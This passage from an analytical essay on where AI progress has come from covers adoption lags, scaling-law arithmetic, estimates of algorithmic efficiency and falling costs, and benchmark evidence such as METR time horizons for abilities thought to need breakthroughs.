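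All these lags depend on the dates chosen. Hsu calls the 1986 work a rediscovery, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core of backpropagation in 1970. Counting from 1970 makes the lag 42 years. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and if that counts as routine use, the lag from 1986 is only about ten years. Step-by-step reasoning could also be dated earlier, to 2017, when a DeepMind team trained a model to write out its working on algebra problems. That would make the lag seven years instead of about three. With any of these dates, the older ideas took longer to be absorbed than the transformer, but how much longer depends on the dates used.

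### Algorithms and datasets

AlexNet came 26 years after backpropagation and only three years after ImageNet. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked for the same pattern in six famous results.

| Result | Year | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
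| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms behind major AI breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average when the breakthroughs happened, while the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that good algorithms often lie unused in the literature until somebody assembles the right data. If so, working on datasets could speed up breakthroughs severalfold.

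Six cases chosen for their publicity are weak evidence for this. The first one looks wrong, since Microsoft was still announcing human parity in conversational speech as a new achievement in 2016, although dropping it hardly changes the averages. A more serious problem is that he dated each algorithm from the earliest member of its family but each dataset from the particular version used. He gave GoogLeNet the date of the first convolutional networks, though its own design was new in 2014. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the result, so the lag for that dataset had to be zero.

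He also left out hardware. Deep Blue's custom chips examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and that speed probably mattered more than its library of 700,000 grandmaster games.

In 2016 he thought existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough, given the right data, for machines to pass standardised exams and write long compositions at human level within a few years. By 2023, language models trained on enormous amounts of text were passing many such exams, so he was right about the value of data. But they ran on far more hardware than anyone had in 2016, and they used the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. His comparison supports the claim that data was often one of the last things missing, but it doesn't show that the old algorithms would have been enough.

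### Whether the lags have shortened

In the first table, ideas from before 2000 all took at least 18 years to be absorbed, and those from after 2010 took at most about three. Part of this drop is an illusion, because an idea from 2022 can't yet have a lag of more than four years, while one from 1986 has had 40 years to succeed. The table also includes only ideas that have already succeeded. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and have proposed remedies ever since. If a remedy from the 1990s turns out to be the key to continual learning, it will join the table with a lag of more than 30 years.

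Another approach is to measure the age of the methods used in recent models. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From his dates, the median method was 3.4 years old when Meta published its account of Llama 3 in July 2024, and 2.4 years old when DeepSeek released V3 that December. These ages often overstate how long methods took to be adopted. For example, the transformer counts as seven years old in Llama 3, although developers had used it for most of that time. On the other hand, large language models are recent, so methods invented specifically for them couldn't be very old.

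Companies also adopt some ideas late. DeepSeek used warp specialization, a way of dividing work within a graphics chip, almost 11 years after it was published. And companies apply what they know unevenly. In a study of 809 language models, Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency.

There are good reasons to think the shortening is partly real. Far more people work in AI than in 1986, so someone tries a promising idea soon after it appears. Researchers also share code, as AlexNet's creators did with their program for training on graphics cards. Hsu says the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

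Inventors also now test their ideas at a much larger scale before publishing than they used to, so other developers have less to check. Barnett estimates that the experiments for DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design that uses only part of the network for each word, used about 3,000 times as much compute as those for the transformer.

Copying can be even faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI suggests that just knowing something is possible persuades competitors to work on it. The speed of copying is still limited, because a new training run may take three months even when a company knows exactly what to do.

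Epoch AI also finds that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only a rough guide to how fast ideas spread, because a developer can copy an ability by training on a rival's outputs without learning the method behind it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that scientists take up each generation of language models faster than the last, but adoption by users is an even rougher guide, because using a finished model is much easier than building one.

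Secrecy slows the absorption of new ideas. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in 2024 that the top AI companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the industry withholds key information. A 2026 *Science* article, reprinted by Roughly Daily, adds that Chinese companies consistently publish more papers than American ones.

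Secrecy may slow the spread of an idea between companies, but it also makes the lag between publication and use harder to measure. DeepSeek published its own version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, in the same report as the model that used it, so the measured lag was zero. If a company uses an idea for a year before publishing it, the lag is minus one year. In 1986 the inventors worked at universities and published first, so the old and new figures don't measure quite the same thing.

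The longest lags are a poor guide to how long the next idea will take to be absorbed. Backpropagation took 26 years mainly because fast chips and labelled pictures didn't exist, and both are now plentiful. An idea that runs on today's chips and data would more likely take about three years. One that needs a new kind of chip or data nobody has collected, such as records of long jobs with slow results, could take much longer.

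The past lags overlapped, so adding them together doesn't make sense either. Fifteen of the 18 years that LSTM took to be absorbed fell within the 26 that backpropagation took, and the same fall in the price of computing helped end both lags. If several ideas are missing today, the field could absorb some of them at the same time, provided somebody has found them.

### How often new ideas cause sudden jumps

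An idea could spend years in development and then improve performance all at once. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in performance, to judge how likely AI is to produce one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the jump could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

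The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused the jumps in those 12 trends, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons, the eventual result of Szilard's idea, raised the power of explosives per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

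Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly smoothly from 1984 to 2018. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and at that pace it would have reached AlexNet's 15.3% about three years later than it did. But that trend is based on only two contests, and two AI cases are too few to establish a rule.

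Grace (2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one made the crossing, about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Neural networks were in a somewhat similar position before 2012. In 2011 a Swiss network called DanNet won four image-recognition contests, but on smaller datasets, and most of the field took little notice.

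New ideas may matter more for the pace of progress afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discovery of a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures, which is a mild reason to expect general ability in AI to rise more smoothly than the score on any one test.

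AlexNet changed the methods of nearly a whole field, yet it was only modestly ahead of the trend in the study's graph of image-recognition errors. A smooth curve of AI performance is therefore weak evidence that no conceptual breakthrough contributed to it.

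## Measurements of where AI progress has come from

Several ideas could have contributed to a smooth curve of AI performance, so researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. Most start from a scaling law.

### A scaling law in full

The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 DeepMind study that introduced the Chinchilla model:

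L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it hasn't seen. The error on each token (a word or fragment of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict every next word of human writing. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

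Gundlach and colleagues list the published constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), and then to a training run with ten times the compute. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the larger run can have about 3.16 times as many of each.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
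|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Model-size term, A / N^α | 0.0835 | 0.0564 |
| Text term, B / D^β | 0.1632 | 0.1182 |
| Loss, L | 1.9367 | 1.8646 |

The smaller model assigns the correct next token a probability of 14.4% on a geometric average, and the larger one assigns it 15.5%. A model at the loss floor would assign it 18.5%. The text term is about twice the size of the model-size term, and a bigger model would not shrink it, so spending all the extra compute on model size would only reduce the loss to 1.89.

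When compute is split optimally between model size and training text, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, or a little over three years of growth at the recent fourfold annual rate.

A developer can use this formula to predict a model's average error before training it, but not how low that error must be for the model to be superhuman. Language models passed people on this measure long ago. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than a model about the size of the first GPT, which could do very little besides predict text.

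Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide large improvements on a few difficult ones. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 50%. This might make the difference between a failed proof and a correct one, but it lowers the loss by only 0.004, about an eighteenth of the improvement in the table. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, because it covers only pretraining.

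Even the floor on loss depends on the text. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 in their own work, but list estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for different collections. A loss of 1.85 that is mediocre on one collection could therefore be impossible on another.

### Separating methods from compute

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers multiply this gain by the compute actually used and call the result "effective compute". To estimate the gain, they need to know how well models from different years performed and how much compute each one used.

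*Algorithmic progress in language models* was the first large study of how quickly algorithms for language models have improved. It fitted a scaling law, with an added term for the date, to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months.

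Compute contributed even more. In Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the figures, compute grew by about seven powers of ten over the period and efficiency by a little over four, so compute accounts for about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since described its weaknesses in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The formula assumes that methods improve exponentially with time and that every lab has equally good methods on a given date. The second assumption is plainly false. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate their effects on scores. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

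The first assumption matters more here. The formula produces a smooth exponential whether the gains came in hundreds of small steps or a few big ones, so a smooth result isn't evidence for either.

Other estimates vary widely, and the error bars on the ones Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The simplest method, drawing a line through the few models that reached the same score with less and less compute, has occasionally given 30,000-fold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year including training after pretraining, with an 80% range of two- to 50-fold, though he admits his answer might change from day to day.

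*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that roughly agree: the eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain per year, and a threefold annual gain calculated from the prices of AI services. The first concerns training a model to predict text and the third concerns the cost of using one to answer questions, so there was no strong reason for them to match, and the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

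### A few large changes

Gundlach and colleagues tested particular innovations more directly, by training models with and without them. They started with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements evidently have overlapping effects.

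Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold. The earlier study had found 22,000-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing factor seems to come from gains that grow with scale. The team trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted the loss above the floor to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components. To match the transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute to the power of about 1.33 (0.089 / 0.067). The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Replacing the 2017 components with modern ones raised the exponent only slightly, to 0.093.

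The table gives the team's estimates for single changes, including those they took from other researchers.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 77-fold at 2017 budgets, 352-fold at 2023 budgets | Yes |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets | Yes |
| Mixture of experts, which uses part of the network for each token | About twofold | Treated as constant |
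| Better ways of cutting text into tokens | About 1.7-fold | Unknown |
| Better selection of training text | Up to threefold | Unknown |
| Each smaller component tested | Under twofold | Apparently not |

By 2023, the first two changes made up 88% of the gain the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is the best available evidence that progress in pretraining came mostly from a few large changes.

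The 3,360-fold estimate depends on a very large extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics chips, and the team extended the results by a factor of about 100,000 to reach 2023 levels of compute. Changing the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the line still passes through the measured small-scale results. Developers have also spent years tuning transformers and hardly any time tuning LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Two changes accounted for most of the gain in all these variations, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

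A gain can also grow with scale without coming from a big idea. The Chinchilla correction was only a better fit to a curve, but in the team's formula its benefit rises from 3.7-fold at 2023 compute budgets (about 10²² operations) to roughly 18-fold at 10²⁴, because the old advice gets worse as models grow. The correction would rank near the top of a list of large gains, although it didn't require discovering a new way for a machine to learn.

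These results also make "the rate of algorithmic progress" hard to define. If a developer kept the same mixture-of-experts transformer design and trained a larger version every year, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold. So a steady trend in measured algorithmic progress might come from one idea in 2017 followed by years of spending on compute. If compute growth then slowed, this kind of progress would slow too.

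Small experiments could also miss valuable ideas. The team points out that a method might do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers could already have tried it and discarded it.

### How much came from data

The two large changes can't explain everything. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. In his article for Epoch AI, he concludes that much of the improvement came from data. Developers now filter web text heavily, write synthetic examples for the skills they want, and pay billions of dollars for training material. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence against the view that one old idea plus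 more compute explains the trend.

His clearest example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it requires a teacher that has already been trained, so on its own it doesn't explain how the best model gets better. Some studies have tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so Ho isn't sure that his explanation fits the measurements.

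### Whether reasoning models changed the slope

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. The mathematics index shows how such a scale works. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

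σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. This lets researchers compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided the benchmarks have some models in common.

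The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line, an exponential and one that shoots up to infinity. They tested how well each curve predicted models released over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so this is better evidence of a speed-up than of a sudden break.

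WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

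An Epoch AI update using data from September 2026 estimates that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for non-reasoning models. On the fitted lines, reasoning models began about 4.7 points ahead, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' study of technological jumps would not have counted this as one, because its lowest threshold was ten years of progress. The faster rate mattered much more. By June 2026 the reasoning trend had risen almost 25 points, whereas the old rate would have produced about 11.

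The old slope of six points is somewhat suspect because it starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals in March 2023. The best score rose by only 0.3 points over the following year, then non-reasoning models gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. The slope therefore averages a nearly flat year with a fast one, and the fast year began months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Some non-reasoning models may have learned from reasoning models' outputs, but those released before September 2024 mostly couldn't have. Reasoning training was probably a large cause of the speed-up, but not the only one.

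Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that achieving the same effect as the innovation through pretraining would have taken about ten times the compute. Epoch AI warns that this figure depends on how long the model thinks before answering. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The gain therefore comes partly from a better method and partly from compute that the developer has moved from training to use.

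### What falling costs add

Prices give a separate measure of progress that doesn't require knowing how much compute went into training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

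The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, or roughly 1.5 times as much each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a sixth of a 13-fold annual fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which many companies can sell, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, which it attributed to better algorithms, was about threefold a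 year.

Newer models also use fewer tokens to reach the same result. Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

These figures don't measure progress towards abilities that no system has yet, because a price can only start falling after some model has reached the score. But falling prices do affect whether an ability requires a breakthrough or only more engineering, since that depends on what cost is feasible. If the 13-fold trend continued, an approach that costs a thousand times too much today would become affordable in under three years, so an ability that seems to need a new idea might only need cheaper computation.

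### Many small steps or a few large ideas

Methods could become 1,000 times more efficient over nine years through 90 evenly spaced improvements of 8% each, or through three ideas that each raised efficiency tenfold and took developers about three years to adopt and tune. A graph of efficiency based on a few dozen noisy results from different companies would look nearly the same in both cases.

Competition smooths the graph further. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Recent jumps are smaller than those from GPT-4 and o1-preview. Large ideas may have become rarer, but the jumps would also shrink if companies released new versions more often and copied each other's ideas faster.

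A larger version of Gundlach's experiment could show whether progress came from many small steps or a few large ideas. Researchers would take one of today's best training recipes and remove its innovations in reinforcement learning, data selection and network design, both one at a time and in groups, because their effects overlap. They would retune each version and train it at several scales. If progress came from many small steps, no single removal would reduce performance much more than the others. If it came from a few large ideas, removing one or two would undo most of the gain, and the loss would probably grow with scale.

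The first step needn't be expensive. A transformer run of 10²⁰ operations, several hundred times larger than those in the study, takes about three days on one modern chip. Dozens of such runs, with LSTMs tuned as carefully as transformers, would show whether the transformer's lead keeps doubling. Only the large companies can afford the test at the scale of their best models, and they probably have many of the results already.

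The size of a gain wouldn't prove that an idea was new, as the Chinchilla correction shows. Better evidence would be an old method that stops improving before it reaches the new method's score. The compute-equivalent gain would then have no finite value, because no amount of extra compute would make up the difference. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case in their definitions but didn't find it with LSTMs, which kept improving, though more slowly, up to the largest size they trained.

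## Tests of the abilities said to be missing

To check whether current methods will reach the abilities AI still lacks, we can test today's systems on each ability that people once said would need a breakthrough. This is more direct than looking at where past gains came from, which doesn't answer the question. In 2022, Russell gave a good reason to test the abilities separately, pointing out that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan at all, while the reverse is true of a chess program.

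*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of the broadest attempts to test AI models for the abilities they are said to lack. It scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
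| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are more than a year old, and several would be higher today. The total can also mislead, because a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next.

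### Language understanding

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped no program could pass with statistical tricks. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program has to answer what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, while guessing would have scored about 45%. By 2019 a language model had scored 90% on questions of this type.

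Language models did well on broader tests soon afterwards. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Russell had expected progress of this kind. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out later that year, he thought that within a decade search engines might answer questions from what they had read, understanding it "in a shallow sense".

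Models still have trouble with some language tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People who expect engineering to be enough can make a strong argument from this case. The transformer was already two years old when Russell published his list in 2019, and most of the later improvement came from enlarging it and training it on human feedback. People who think new breakthroughs are needed can reply that the transformer was the breakthrough, and that Russell hadn't yet seen its full effect. They can also say that the models still lack real understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) accepted that systems had beaten Levesque's test, but not that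 those systems had common sense.

The last reply is hard to test. If "real" understanding means using language well enough to do the work that depends on language, known methods have produced most of it since 2019. Superhuman AI may not need "real" understanding if the term means something that no performance could demonstrate.

### Long tasks

Russell considered long-term planning the most important missing ability, and METR's time horizon is the best-known test of anything like it. An ordinary benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but not what the difference would mean in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed human working time as the unit instead.

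METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

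Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, and b sets how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the agent should succeed at 20% of ten-hour tasks, which are five times as long as its 50% horizon. If the curve held at the extremes, the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

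Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
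| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test suite was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January version, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks for the November update, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

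The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons. METR's January analysis found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023, and the November figure is roughly 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

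In a smaller correction, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in its own estimates that had inflated recent horizons more than older ones. The fix reduced some horizons by up to 20%.

Doubling the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models went through this easier range in about 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. But this can't explain the later rise from 30 minutes to a 40-hour week, which is more than six doublings and took about two years.

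The more serious dispute is about what the tasks leave out. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project could do. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, but people often read the graph that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes that reading.

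OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data from real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 46% figure suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

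The gap is wider at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons he would expect METR to find for similar models. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which was only about nine minutes. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

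Some of the gap could also come from tasks that nobody could do; Naam discusses an objection about such tasks. If 15% of the jobs that employees hand to an agent are impossible or too vague, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks would matter much less at 50% reliability, but the gap there is still more than tenfold, so they probably aren't the whole explanation.

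METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". There are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

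Developers trained models by reinforcement learning on longer tasks and gave them tools and a place to keep notes, without adding the kind of planning module Russell had in mind. The models now write a plan, split it into parts and revise it when something fails, so at least part of the ability to plan came from engineering.

Russell argued that people can plan for years because they invent useful levels of description. His defenders can reasonably reply that a language model may not have to invent any, because human text already contains many, such as "write the login page" or "find the bug", along with the steps inside each one. The best test would be a long job in a domain where people have never worked out how to break the work into parts.

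### Managing one's own thinking

Russell has worked on this ability since at least 1991, when he and Eric Wefald published *Do the Right Thing*, a book on how to act well with limited time to think. The basic idea is that thinking is an action with a cost. A further piece of thinking is worth

(expected result of the best choice after thinking) − (expected result of the best choice now) − (cost of the time)

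Suppose one route home always takes 30 minutes, and another takes either 20 or 50 with equal probability. A driver who knows nothing more should take the first. Checking the traffic lets the driver take the second route when it is fast and the first otherwise, which lowers the average to 25 minutes, so checking is worth it if it takes less than five minutes.

Reasoning models don't need to calculate this explicitly. Reinforcement learning favours lines of thought that lead to right answers, and developers can also penalise length. Early models managed their thinking rather badly. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a reasoning model that produced 13 solutions to the sum in the title. Newer models need far fewer tokens to reach the same results.

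Forbidding written reasoning is one way to see how much it contributes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* made the model answer at once, without a chain of thought (CoT). Its estimated 50% time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a week when it can reason and use tools. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but working through the steps evidently helps a great deal.

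The shorter figure is also remarkable, given that the same researchers had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra also did much better than earlier models at puzzles that seem to need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups. Based on Russell's complaint about circuits, we would expect slow progress here, because a network that answers at once can't use its own written steps as a loop. The estimate doesn't show whether the improvement came from a larger network, better training or a change in design.

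Reinforcement learning and language models had both existed for years before o1, so this ability is also evidence for the view that engineering is enough. Those who think new breakthroughs are needed can argue that letting a network write out intermediate steps gave it the loop that Russell said circuits lacked. On that reading, he was right about the gap, but developers closed it more easily than he expected. Neither reading supports his assumption that each missing ability needs a separate new idea.

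### Learning a new task from a few examples

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known measure of this ability. In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, based on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

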